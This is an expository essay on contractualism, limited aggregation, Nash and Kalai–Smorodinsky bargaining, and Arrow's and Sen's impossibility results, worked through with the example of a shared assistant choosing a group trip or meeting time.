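Scanlon's test is about general principles, so applying it to a single trip is a simplification. One simple method is to measure a person's complaint against a plan as the points they lose compared with their best available plan. The assistant then picks the plan whose largest complaint is smallest.

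| Option | Complaints of A, B, C | Largest | Complaints of A, B, C without P | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 40 | 40 | – | – |
| Q | 20, 20, 25 | 25 | 0, 0, 25 | 25 |
| R | 40, 35, 5 | 40 | 20, 15, 5 | 20 |
| S | 55, 45, 0 | 55 | 35, 25, 0 | 35 |

When all four plans are available, this method works like minimax regret and picks Q. If we added the complaints instead, we would get 40 for P, 65 for Q, 80 for R and 100 for S, which gives the utilitarian ranking. The method therefore picks Q over P only because it does not add the complaints together.

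If C has already vetoed P, the best remaining plan for A and B is Q. Their complaints against R shrink to 20 and 15, so R now has the smallest maximum complaint. The assistant therefore has to decide whether to count A's complaint about not getting P, even though P was vetoed. There is a good case for not counting it, since A was never entitled to P at C's expense. Counting it would also give A a reason to propose plans that C is sure to veto, because having P on the list is enough to move the choice from R to Q, which A prefers.

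The result also depends on how complaints are measured. If they were measured by how little each person gains, rather than by how far each falls short of their best plan, the person who gains least would have the strongest complaint, and the method would pick S, as maximin does.

Scanlon himself asks what people in a given position generally have reason to want, which can differ from what a particular person prefers, and he doesn't reduce complaints to numbers like these. He also allows objections unrelated to how well off someone ends up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a lawn that will survive as long as at least 90% of people keep off it. Someone could reject a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, even if the alternative is that nobody may. The objection is about disrespect, so it can be made even though banning everyone would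 leave some people worse off and nobody better off. Similarly, if an assistant booked Q because A's messages were the most forceful, C could object to being treated that way regardless of the points.

Allowing such objections makes the test more plausible but harder to apply. Critics argue that the test becomes circular, because if C may reject a principle for being unfair, a prior judgment about fairness decides the result. Contractualists reply that C can't object simply that the principle is unfair. C has to point to something about how the principle treats C, such as giving weight to race or to forceful language, and the principle is unfair only if that objection is stronger than other people's objections to the alternatives. This answers the charge of circularity, but an assistant would still need to judge how serious disrespect is compared with, say, an inconvenient flight.

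### One large loss or many small ones

Comparing complaints one by one often gives moderate results with three people, but in larger groups the results can differ greatly from those of adding up losses. Suppose a company's assistant has to schedule a weekly meeting for 101 people. A late meeting would make one person miss the last direct train home, a loss of 35 points. An early one would mean a loss of 1 point for each of the other hundred. The total loss is 35 points for the late meeting and 100 for the early one, so a utilitarian would pick the late one. A contractualist who measures complaints by points would compare the individual losses, 35 and 1, and pick the early one, even if the meeting had a million other participants.

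Refusing to add up different people's losses is attractive when the losses differ greatly in kind. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagines that we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Many people think we should save Ann however many headaches we could prevent, but a utilitarian has to disagree once the number is large enough.

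The refusal looks much worse when the losses are similar. If each of the hundred people stood to lose 34 points from the early meeting, a direct comparison would still favour the one who stands to lose 35, and the group would lose 3,400 points to save that person 35. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a choice of this kind, in which a person called Blue and many others will all die at 30. We can give Blue 40 more years, or give Blue and each of the others 5 more years. Blue can complain of losing 35 years under the second option, while nobody else can complain of losing more than 5 under the first. If we compared people one by one, we would therefore have to give Blue the 40 years even if there were a million others, a conclusion Parfit thought clearly false.

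Parfit offered another explanation of why we sometimes favour one person over many. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each, and we can spare either Blue or the others. Most of us would spare Blue. Now suppose that everyone faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all of them or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Giving all the relief to Blue now seems wrong, although comparing complaints one by one still favours it. Parfit concluded that we favour Blue in the first case because Blue would otherwise be much worse off than the others. A contractualist could therefore let people combine their complaints, as long as complaints from people who are worse off count for more.

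Scanlon replied that letting complaints combine would make contractualism far more demanding, because the small benefits that your sacrifice would bring to many strangers could add up to a strong case for making it. An assistant's designer may worry less about this because the assistant has no life of its own to protect, but its users do have lives to protect. In the version where each of the hundred loses 34 points, combining complaints can require a single user to give up a lot for the group.

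### Equal losses

Suppose instead that one person loses 35 points if the meeting is late, and five people lose 35 points each if it is early. Every complaint is now equally strong, so comparing them in pairs gives a tie. The five can't break the tie by pointing out that there are more of them, because none of them suffers the losses of the other four.

The philosopher John Taurek discussed the life-and-death version in 1977. Five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one on another, the tide is rising, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Taurek denied that the numbers by themselves give the lifeguard a reason to save the five, and favoured tossing a coin. A coin toss gives each of the six a 50% chance of being saved, and any other procedure would give at least one of them a lower chance.

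Most people think the lifeguard should save the five, and Scanlon tried to explain why without adding up complaints. If there were one swimmer on each rock, their claims would balance and a coin toss would be right. If a second swimmer were on the first rock and the lifeguard still tossed a coin, the second swimmer's presence would make no difference, and that swimmer could object that the lifeguard was treating their life as if it didn't count. To give that life some weight, the lifeguard has to let it break the tie, and so should go to the first rock.

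Michael Otsuka objected in 2001 that this brings aggregation back in. The second swimmer's claim is no stronger than the lone swimmer's, so comparing just those two gives another tie. The second swimmer's claim decides the outcome only because the first swimmer's has already cancelled the lone swimmer's, so the two claims win together. A defender can reply that the second swimmer objects only on their own behalf, to being ignored. But the coin toss doesn't obviously ignore that swimmer, who gets the same 50% chance as everyone else.

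Even if Scanlon's argument works, it applies only to ties. If one person would lose 35 points from the late meeting and five people would each lose 35 from the early one, the argument supports the late meeting. If the one person's loss rises to 36, there is no longer a tie, and one-by-one comparison supports the early meeting, so a single extra point outweighs the 35-point losses of four additional people. Contractualists could treat 35 and 36 as roughly equal complaints, but they would have to say how close two losses must be for the number of people to matter.

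### Counting only comparable claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, offers a more systematic answer. Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person's life, but would save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, *Aggregate Relevant Claims*, fits both judgments. It adds up claims, but counts only those that are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* traces the idea to Frances Kamm. Such views are called limited aggregation.

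Voorhoeve's rationale appeals to the priority people may give to their own interests. Someone may decently refuse to become bedridden to save a stranger's life, but may not refuse to endure a headache to do so. A headache is therefore too small to count against a death, even when many people would have headaches.

To apply the principle to points, suppose a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim. If one person would lose 35 and a hundred would lose 1 each, the small claims don't count and the assistant protects the one. If a hundred would lose 34 each, their claims count and together far outweigh the one person's. Both results seem right. The cut-off is harder to defend, since a million losses of 17 would count for nothing against one loss of 35, while two losses of 18 would outweigh it. A gradual discount would soften this jump, but it would also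 let enough small losses outweigh the large one, unless it reduced the weight of the smallest losses to zero.

Critics also object that the principle can make choices depend on irrelevant options. Suppose an assistant can meet the claims of only one of three groups, and a claim must still be at least half as strong as its strongest competitor.

| Group | People | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
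| X | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Y | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 100 |

If the assistant can help only Y or Z, the claims in Z count, and Z wins by 100 to 60. If it can also help X, the claims in Z drop out because they are too weak to count against X's 40, and Y beats X by 60 to 40. The assistant switches from Z to Y because helping X has become possible, although it doesn't help X in either case. The pairwise comparisons also form a cycle: Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z because Z's claims are too weak to count against X's.

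Horton (2021) reviews views of this kind and finds that both the dependence on irrelevant options and the cycles are problems for them. A defender can reply that X is relevant, because its strong claim changes which other claims deserve attention. This reply is reasonable for the ten people in Z when the alternative is to help X, but it is less convincing when the assistant goes on to help Y, whose claims are no stronger than before.

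In his doctoral thesis, van Gils (2019) concludes that versions of contractualism that always protect one person with a large claim against many with small ones work only when there are at most two groups of competing claimants. His alternative can handle any number of groups but can't guarantee that protection, and he thinks contractualists should accept this for the sake of a usable theory. A shared assistant would often have the same problem, because its users can easily split into more than two groups.

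### Before or after a risk resolves

When losses are uncertain, the strength of a complaint depends on when we assess it. Suppose the colleagues must commit to a plan before they know who will be in A's, B's or C's position, and each is equally likely to be in any of them. In advance, each can expect to gain most from P, so nobody has a complaint against it. Afterwards, whoever is in C's position has a complaint of 40. Contractualists who assess complaints before the outcome is known (*ex ante*) would therefore choose P, and those who assess them afterwards (*ex post*) would choose Q.

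Scanlon took the later standpoint in 1998. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the earlier one with an example. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for the other 1,000, and we know from their genes who they are.

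With vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. After the fact, a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the ex post view favours vaccine 1. Frick thinks this is a mistake. Suppose that for one child, Ann, a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, while vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we could tell each of them that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

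Frick's ranking depends on more than the number of deaths. Vaccine 3 leads to about as many deaths as vaccine 2, but he ranks vaccine 3 below vaccine 1 because 1,000 identifiable children have no chance of surviving under vaccine 3 and can object to that in advance. Scanlon has since moved away from his original view and credited Frick's argument.

But when everyone faces the same risks, the ex ante view can be hard to distinguish from utilitarianism. It leads to P for the same reason that Harsanyi's observer chooses P. The two views differ when people can tell in advance that the risks are unequal. If C likes cities and the others like mountains, C can predict the losses and object before the first booking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an Amish farmer lives under a flight path and bears a small risk from falling debris without benefiting from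 air travel. One answer to him is that he benefits from a broader principle that lets people pursue their own ways of life even if this puts others at slight risk. The same answer could apply to C if the assistant's policy covered many kinds of decision and C gained overall from the others.

Rüger objects that Frick's ex ante view gives too much importance to whether we know who will lose. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and we can see that Zeta is in the only one made of ordinary glass. We must choose whether the villain fires at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25, whose stronger glass will keep the hostages alive but leave them disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 instead of 10. Contractualists should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the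 villain fires at the ordinary glass and about 9.52 if he fires at the stronger glass. On the ex ante view, we should then let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do, since firing at the ordinary box kills exactly one person whether or not we know who it is.

A defender of Frick could reply that the opaque boxes matter because every hostage would now want us to take the risk. But if ignorance can remove a complaint, a designer could avoid complaints by preventing the assistant from finding out which users its policy will hurt. Frick partly guards against this by excusing ignorance only where finding out would demand more than could reasonably be expected of us. An assistant that already has its users' calendars and past messages could often find out with almost no effort.

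*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen) proposes a middle position, in which the strength of people's objections depends on both the harm they actually suffer and the risks they have to live with. On a view like this, a colleague who ends up in C's position after a fair draw would still have a complaint about plan P, though probably a weaker one than a colleague who was certain to end up there.

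## Bargaining rules between the sum and the veto

C's veto removes plan P, but it leaves Q, R and S, and the colleagues disagree about those too. Bargaining theory, a field shared by economics and game theory, studies which outcome a group would or should reach among those that everyone prefers to the fallback. The best-known answer is the Nash product, which picks R because it gives the largest result when people's gains are multiplied together. The mathematician John Nash derived this rule from a set of conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, and showed that no other rule meets all of them.

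### Nash's four axioms

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out Nash's axioms for groups of any size.

*Efficiency* means that the rule picks only Pareto efficient options, such as Q, R and S.

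*Symmetry* means the rule treats two people alike if swapping them leaves the set of available gains unchanged. Suppose one plan gives A 50 and C 30, another gives A 30 and C 50, and B gets the same from both. Then the rule can't favour either plan. Nash saw this as an assumption of equal bargaining skill.

*Independence of units* means that multiplying all of one person's gains by a positive number doesn't change the choice. Nash built this into his definition of utility, and Kıbrıs states it as a separate axiom.

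*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that if the rule picks R from Q, R and S, it still picks R after Q sells out. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should also be willing to rule out some of the other bargains.

If the rule allows ties, these axioms lead to the product in a few steps. Suppose two plans give B the same gain, but one gives A 20 and C 30, while the other gives A 40 and C 15. If we count A's gains in units of 20 and C's in units of 15, the plans give A and C (1, 2) and (2, 1), which are mirror images. Symmetry therefore requires a tie, and since units don't matter, the original plans tie as well. The same argument works for any factor, not just 2, so the rule must treat two plans as tied whenever we can turn one into the other by multiplying one person's gain by some number and dividing another's by the same number.

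Q gives gains of (70, 60, 10). Multiplying C's gain by 3 and dividing A's by 3 gives an imaginary plan worth (23.3, 60, 30), which ties with Q. Dividing B's gain by 4/3 and multiplying A's by 4/3 then gives (31.1, 45, 30), which also ties with Q. R gives B and C the same gains as this last plan but gives A 50, so efficiency ranks R above it and therefore above Q. Similar steps turn S into (31.8, 45, 30), which also ranks below R. None of these steps changes the product of the gains, so the plan with the largest product always ranks highest. The imaginary plans are legitimate because, by independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ranking of Q and R can't depend on what else is available.

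Nash's own proof differs because he let people agree on lotteries. If the assistant could draw lots, the best choice would be roughly an 85% chance of R and a 15% chance of P. The expected gains would be about 56, 50 and 25, with a product of about 69,600, compared with 67,500 for R alone. C would veto P if it were certain but should accept this small chance of it.

Nash's method for proving that the axioms require this lottery starts by measuring each person's gain in units that make the lottery worth 1 to them. No available option can then have a total above 3, because mixing a little of it into the lottery would raise the product of the gains, which the lottery already maximizes. (P and R each total 3 in these units, Q about 2.85 and S about 2.74.) All the available options therefore belong to the larger, symmetric set of all combinations of gains that total at most 3. Efficiency and symmetry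 require a gain of 1 for each person when choosing from that set. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then requires the same choice from the available options.

Lotteries aren't always possible or permitted. Nakamura (2025) defines the rule for cases without them in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, and the rest of the trip example leaves lotteries out.

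### Units and bargaining power

Multiplying C's gains by 4 raises the product to 168,000 for Q, 270,000 for R and 171,500 for S. R still wins, because every product is four times as large. The same rescaling changed the sum's choice earlier, and it would also change maximin's choice from S to R. The product selects the same option however an assistant scales each user's utilities, as long as the ratios between that user's gains are right.

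Changing the fallback, however, can change the choice. Suppose C finds a cheap direct train, so that travelling separately becomes 25 points better for C. C's gains fall to −15 under Q, 5 under R and 10 under S, so C now vetoes Q as well as P. The product of the gains is 50 × 45 × 5 = 11,250 for R and 35 × 35 × 10 = 12,250 for S, so the choice moves to S. The plans haven't changed, but C has more bargaining power because C needs the others less.

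The opposite change hurts C. If C's usual route closes and travelling alone becomes 20 points worse, C's gains rise to 15, 30, 50 and 55. Q then wins with 126,000, ahead of R with 112,500. C ends up with a worse plan because C depends more on the group. Real colleagues may haggle this way, but it is hard to defend an assistant treating its users this way unless the fallback was fair.

Attitudes to risk affect bargaining power too. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1 that the country will charge on EU imports. The EU wants a low tariff, and the country wants a high one. If neither side minds risk, maximizing the Nash product gives a tariff of 1/2. If the country dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 1/3. A cautious negotiator may well accept less, but, as Rawls objected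 to Harsanyi, a person's attitude to gambling seems a poor reason to give them less.

The rule can also account for bargaining power explicitly. If we drop the symmetry axiom, the other axioms allow us to raise each person's gain to a power that reflects their weight. Suppose C speaks for a team of four, so C's gain counts four times in the product. S then narrowly beats R.

A designer can also measure gains from an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone. The economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura did this in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), which extended the Nash product from bargaining to social choice, where the aim is to rank options for a whole society. They derived the product from axioms similar to Nash's.

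A very low starting point reduces the advantage of a good outside option, but it also removes the veto. If the starting point is 100 points below separate travel for each colleague, P gives gains of 190, 180 and 95. P wins with a product of about 3.25 million, against 2.99 million for Q, even though C would rather travel alone. The lower the starting point, the less the gains differ between plans in percentage terms, and the more closely the product follows the sum.

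### A family of rules from the sum to maximin

The sum, the product and maximin all belong to one family. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, a paper on traffic tolls, apply it to gains over a reference point. With equal weights, the formula is

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α),

where uᵢ is person *i*'s gain and α, which is at least 0, sets how strongly the rule favours people with small gains. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of the gains takes its place. This ranks options in the same order as the product.

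An extra point for someone whose gain is u adds about u^(−α) to W. At α = 0, every point counts the same. At α = 1, a point for someone who gains 10 counts six times as much as a point for someone who gains 60, and at α = 2 it counts 36 times as much. As α grows without limit, only the smallest gain matters, as in maximin.

The scores are hard to interpret, so the table below converts each one to the gain that would produce the same score if all three people received it.

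| α | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 46.7 | 41.7 | 35 | Q |
| 1 (product) | 34.8 | 40.7 | 35 | R |
| 2 | 22.9 | 39.7 | 35 | R |
| 5 | 13.2 | 36.8 | 35 | R |
| 10 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 35 | S |
| No limit (maximin) | 10 | 30 | 35 | S |

R wins for every α from about 0.5 to about 7.5, so people who disagree considerably about how much extra weight to give small gains could still agree on R.

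*Intuitions of Compromise* prints the formula without the division by 1−α. The omission doesn't affect the ranking when α is below 1, but it reverses the ranking when α is above 1, because 1−α is then negative. At α = 2, the printed version would pick Q, the plan that gives C the least.

The product is the only member of the family that doesn't need a common unit. Shilov and colleagues show that if each person's unit is arbitrary, a few basic axioms rule out everything but the product, possibly with weights. If everyone's gains share a unit, such as money, the whole family is available. They also found that the same tolls in Zurich could look much more or less efficient depending on which comparisons between travellers they allowed. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives a small example in which rescaling one player's utility changes an efficiency measure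 based on the sum but not one based on the product.

There are therefore two arguments for the product. The first is that it strikes a reasonable balance between the total and the worst-off person. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) objects that such a trade-off already assumes we can compare people's gains. The second is that we can't compare them, and the product doesn't require us to. But if we can compare them after all, independence of units gives no reason to choose α = 1 over 0.8 or 2, and a designer who prefers the product has to defend that particular balance.

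### Shares of the best possible gain

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Nakamura explains that it keeps the choice fixed even when removing other options greatly changes the balance of power. Critics think a person's claim on what remains may weaken when their best options disappear.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule for two people. Each person's share is their gain divided by the largest gain they could get from any acceptable option, and the rule is to make these shares equal. A short list of plans may not allow equal shares, so the assistant would pick the plan whose smallest share is largest. Among Q, R and S, the largest possible gains are 70 for A, 60 for B and 35 for C.

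| Option | A's share | B's share | C's share | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 100% | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| R | 71% | 75% | 86% | 71% |
| S | 50% | 58% | 100% | 50% |

The rule agrees with the Nash product on R. It also doesn't depend on units, because multiplying all of C's gains by 4 leaves C's shares unchanged. It can be seen as maximin on a scale where each user's fallback is 0 and best acceptable plan is 1.

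Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that a person not end up with less when new options appear that leave everyone else's best possible gain unchanged. The Nash product violates this condition. Suppose the hotel in Q adds something that only C wants, raising C's gain from 10 to 20. Q's product doubles to 84,000 and overtakes R's, so the choice switches to Q and C's gain falls from 30 to 20 because Q became better for C. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the improved Q gives C only 57% of C's best possible gain, so R remains the choice.

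But a plan that nobody would seriously consider can change the outcome under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Suppose the assistant finds a luxury trip that gives A 200 and B and C 1 each. Its product is only 200, so the choice under the Nash product stays the same. But the trip raises A's best possible gain to 200, and R gives A only 25% of that. The smallest share under Q is still C's 29%, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now selects Q instead of R. This gives A 20 more points and C 20 fewer.

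The difference is smaller in the tariff negotiation. When the candidate country dislikes risk, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets the tariff at 0.38, so the country still loses from its caution, but less than it does under the Nash product.

With more than two people, raising the smallest share may still leave several options tied. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to groups of any size with a lexicographic version, which breaks ties on the smallest share by comparing the next smallest. Nakamura connects the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to the Nash product by requiring independence of irrelevant alternatives only when everyone has the same best possible gain, both before and after the options change. This leads to a family of rules with the two at opposite extremes.

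For a shared assistant, the choice between the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends partly on where the list of plans comes from. If users can add plans freely, the Nash product is safer, because a user can't change the outcome by proposing a plan that would never win. If the list is fixed and sensible, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule may be easier to explain, because the assistant can describe each user's result as a percentage of the best that user could have hoped for.

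### Agreement or aggregation?

*Intuitions of Compromise* found that people mostly prefer the product's choices to the sum's. It treats the product as a contractualist rule, mainly because the product measures each person's gain relative to what they would get by refusing. With that baseline, the product never leaves anyone worse off than if they had refused, so it respects the veto.

There is also some evidence that real negotiation would maximize the Nash product. Kıbrıs describes a game by Ariel Rubinstein in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts, and both lose from delay. If both play well, the second player accepts the first offer, and as the players become more patient, the division approaches the one with the largest Nash product. This happens even if neither player cares about fairness or the other's welfare.

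But maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the gains' logarithms, so this rule also adds up benefits across people. Suppose one plan gives each of 101 people a gain of 50, while another gives a hundred of them 51 and the last person only 10. Under the second plan, the hundred people's gains are each 2% larger, which multiplies the product by about 7.2, while the last person's smaller gain divides it by 5. The second plan therefore has the higher product, even though one person gives up 40 points so that a hundred others can have 1 more each. A contractualist who compares complaints one by one would pick the first plan.

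Unlike the sum, the product approaches zero as any one person's gain does, so no number of small benefits to others can push that person all the way down to their fallback. In a large enough group, though, those benefits can push the person very close to it.

Whether the product avoids interpersonal comparisons depends on what counts as a comparison. The assistant doesn't need to know whether a point for A matters as much as a point for C. But the rule gives a 10% increase in A's gain the same weight as a 10% increase in C's, and somebody has to decide that these should count equally. *Intuitions of Compromise* acknowledges that the product still involves interpersonal comparisons when it is used to choose among efficient options.

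R isn't anyone's first choice, since A and B prefer Q and C prefers S. If the assistant estimates everyone's gains, calculates the products and books R, it is acting as an arbitrator, because the users haven't agreed to R, even if they would have. An error in its estimates could also lead it to book a plan that C would have vetoed. Nash assumed that the bargainers fully knew each other's preferences, but an assistant that has read a few messages rarely knows its users' preferences that well.

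The product is therefore best understood as aggregation within limits set by a veto. It can still be part of a real agreement if the colleagues authorise the assistant to use it, or if the assistant proposes R and books it only if all three accept. A developer can't get the same authority just by building the product into a model's reward, as *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does with the welfare of the user and the model.

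### Paying for a better plan

Suppose now that the colleagues can pay each other, and that each payment adds as many points to the recipient's gain as it takes from the payer's. If the assistant books P and A pays C 20 points' worth, the gains for A, B and C become 70, 80 and 15. Everyone then prefers P with this payment to travelling separately. Compared with Q, A does equally well, B gets 20 more and C gets 5 more.

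C could still object that R would have been worth 30. But if B also pays C 20, the gains become 70, 60 and 35. A and B now do as well as they would under Q, their favourite among the plans that C accepts, and C does as well as under S, C's favourite, so none of them has a reason to want a different plan. P has the largest total, which leaves enough for the payments to match what each person could have got under the alternatives.

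Even if the colleagues agree on the plan, they may still disagree about the payments. Maximizing the sum doesn't settle the amounts, because payments don't change the total. Maximizing the Nash product would divide the 165 points into 55 each, so A would pay 35, B would pay 25 and C would receive 60. A and B may feel that this is too much, since each would do better under Q.

Nash's paper includes an example with the same structure. Bill and Jack can trade several belongings but have no money. The best trade gives Bill 12 points and Jack 5. In that trade, Bill gives up his ball, which is worth 2 points to him and only 1 to Jack, to raise Jack's small gain. If they could use money, and each unit were worth one point to both, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5 units, leaving each with a gain of 9. Money would let them give each object to whoever values it most and divide the gains separately.

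In practice, the person who makes a payment may lose more points than the recipient gains. Under P, A and B can each give up 20 points before they do worse than under Q, while C needs 15 more points to do as well as under Q. P can therefore match Q for everyone if C gains at least 15 points, or three-eighths of the 40 that A and B give up. The calculation changes if one of them is short of money, and some colleagues would find it awkward to pay each other at all.

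Economists also use a weaker test, usually named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which a plan passes if the people who gain *could* compensate those who lose, whether or not they do. P passes this test against travelling separately, since A and B gain 170 points and C loses 5. When payments transfer points one for one, a plan passes the test against another whenever its total is larger, so the test leads to the same choice as the sum. A payment of 20 from A would give C a reason to accept P, but if nobody pays, C is still 5 points worse off and has the same reason to veto P as before.

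## Rankings, false reports and conflicting beliefs

So far the assistant has known how much each colleague gains from each plan. Real users are more likely to say only that they prefer Q to R. They may also exaggerate to get their way, or disagree about what a plan will lead to. Economists have proved that each of these problems limits what a rule for group decisions can achieve.

### Rankings without numbers

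Suppose the assistant knows only how each colleague ranks the options. A and B both rank P first, then Q, R, S and separate travel. C ranks S first, then R, Q, separate travel and P. The assistant can conclude that everyone prefers Q, R and S to separate travel, and that C would veto P. But it can't tell whether C's gain from Q is 10 or 29, so it can't calculate the sum or product of the colleagues' gains.

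Majority voting needs only rankings. A and B prefer P to everything else, so P wins each vote by two to one. In other cases, though, majority voting produces no winner at all. Suppose the colleagues also have to choose a city:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lisbon | Prague | Rome |
| B | Prague | Rome | Lisbon |
| C | Rome | Lisbon | Prague |

A and C prefer Lisbon to Prague, A and B prefer Prague to Rome, and B and C prefer Rome to Lisbon. Whichever city the assistant books, two of the three colleagues would prefer the same other city. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

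If the assistant holds a vote between two of the cities and then puts the winner against the third, the city that sits out the first vote always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the city. If Lisbon faces Prague first, Lisbon wins and then loses to Rome. If Prague faces Rome first, Prague wins and then loses to Lisbon.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would avoid such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

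- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for any rankings people might have.
- *Social ordering*: the result ranks all the options from best to worst, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
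- *Nondictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for example, violates social ordering. Nash's axiom of independence has the same name as Arrow's, but it applies when some options disappear and people's preferences stay the same, rather than when people change their minds about other options.

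One way to prove the theorem is to look for groups that can force a result. A group is *decisive* for x over y if the procedure ranks x above y whenever all its members do and everyone else disagrees. By weak Pareto, the three colleagues together are decisive for every pair. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose A and B are decisive together, and everyone ranks the cities as in the table. A and B both prefer Prague to Rome, so the group ranks Prague above Rome. If the group also ranks Lisbon above Rome, A has overruled B and C, who both prefer Rome. If it doesn't, Lisbon is no higher than Rome and therefore below Prague, so B has overruled A and C, who both prefer Lisbon to Prague. By independence, whoever overruled the other two would do so again however anyone ranked the remaining city.

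This power then extends to other pairs. Suppose A is decisive for Lisbon over Rome. Let A rank the cities Lisbon, Rome, Prague, while B and C both put Rome first. The group ranks Lisbon above Rome because A is decisive for that pair, and Rome above Prague because everybody agrees. It must therefore rank Lisbon above Prague, whatever B and C think about those two cities. Repeating this step for other pairs proves that A is a dictator.

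### How the sum and the veto escape

The utilitarian sum violates independence as Arrow stated it. When we multiplied C's gains by 4, the sum switched from favoring P to favoring R, though nobody's ranking of the two changed. A utilitarian can replace Arrow's condition with one that lets the group's ranking of P and R depend on people's *utilities* from P and R, but on nothing else. The sum meets this condition and Arrow's other four.

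Arrow left this information out deliberately, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The theorem is therefore much less of a problem for designers who accept interpersonal comparisons of utility than for those who agree with him.

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) have pairs of language models negotiate over hospital resources. They take Arrow's theorem to imply that no debate protocol can guarantee a fair result. But they score patients' utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up in one of their measures, which uses information that Arrow's framework excludes. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't show that the models must fail to reach a fair result, though they still may.

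Besides measuring how strongly each person feels, the assistant needs a way to compare those strengths between people. If it scores each person's options on a scale from their worst to their best, the ranking of P and R can depend on a fifth plan, as it did earlier. The Nash product avoids comparing units between people, but its ranking of P and R depends on a third option, the fallback.

A unanimity rule avoids Arrow's impossibility result by not always producing a complete ranking. If the assistant ranks x above y only when all three colleagues prefer x, the rule satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and nondictatorship, and it never produces a cycle. But the four plans and separate travel make ten pairs, and the rule ranks only three of them, by placing Q, R and S above separate travel. The share of pairs ranked falls quickly as groups grow. If each person were equally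 likely to prefer either option in a pair, three users would agree on a quarter of the pairs and ten users on about one in 500.

Calling the unranked pairs ties doesn't turn this into an ordering. Q would tie with P, and P with separate travel, yet Q would rank above separate travel. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that allow such inconsistent ties but meet Arrow's other requirements, apart from nondictatorship. He found that every such rule gives a veto to each member of some set of people, the oligarchs. The group's ranking follows the oligarchs when they all agree and never goes against any one of them. A dictatorship has one oligarch, while under the unanimity rule everyone is an oligarch. A designer who combines rankings in this way therefore has to decide who gets a veto.

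### Unanimity against private choice

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that weak Pareto, which looks like the least controversial of Arrow's conditions, can conflict with letting people control their own private affairs. His liberal condition requires only that at least two people each have one pair of options, differing just in a private matter of theirs, for which their own preference decides the group's ranking. No rule can meet this condition, satisfy weak Pareto and avoid cycles for all possible preferences.

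Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man's first choice is for the prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

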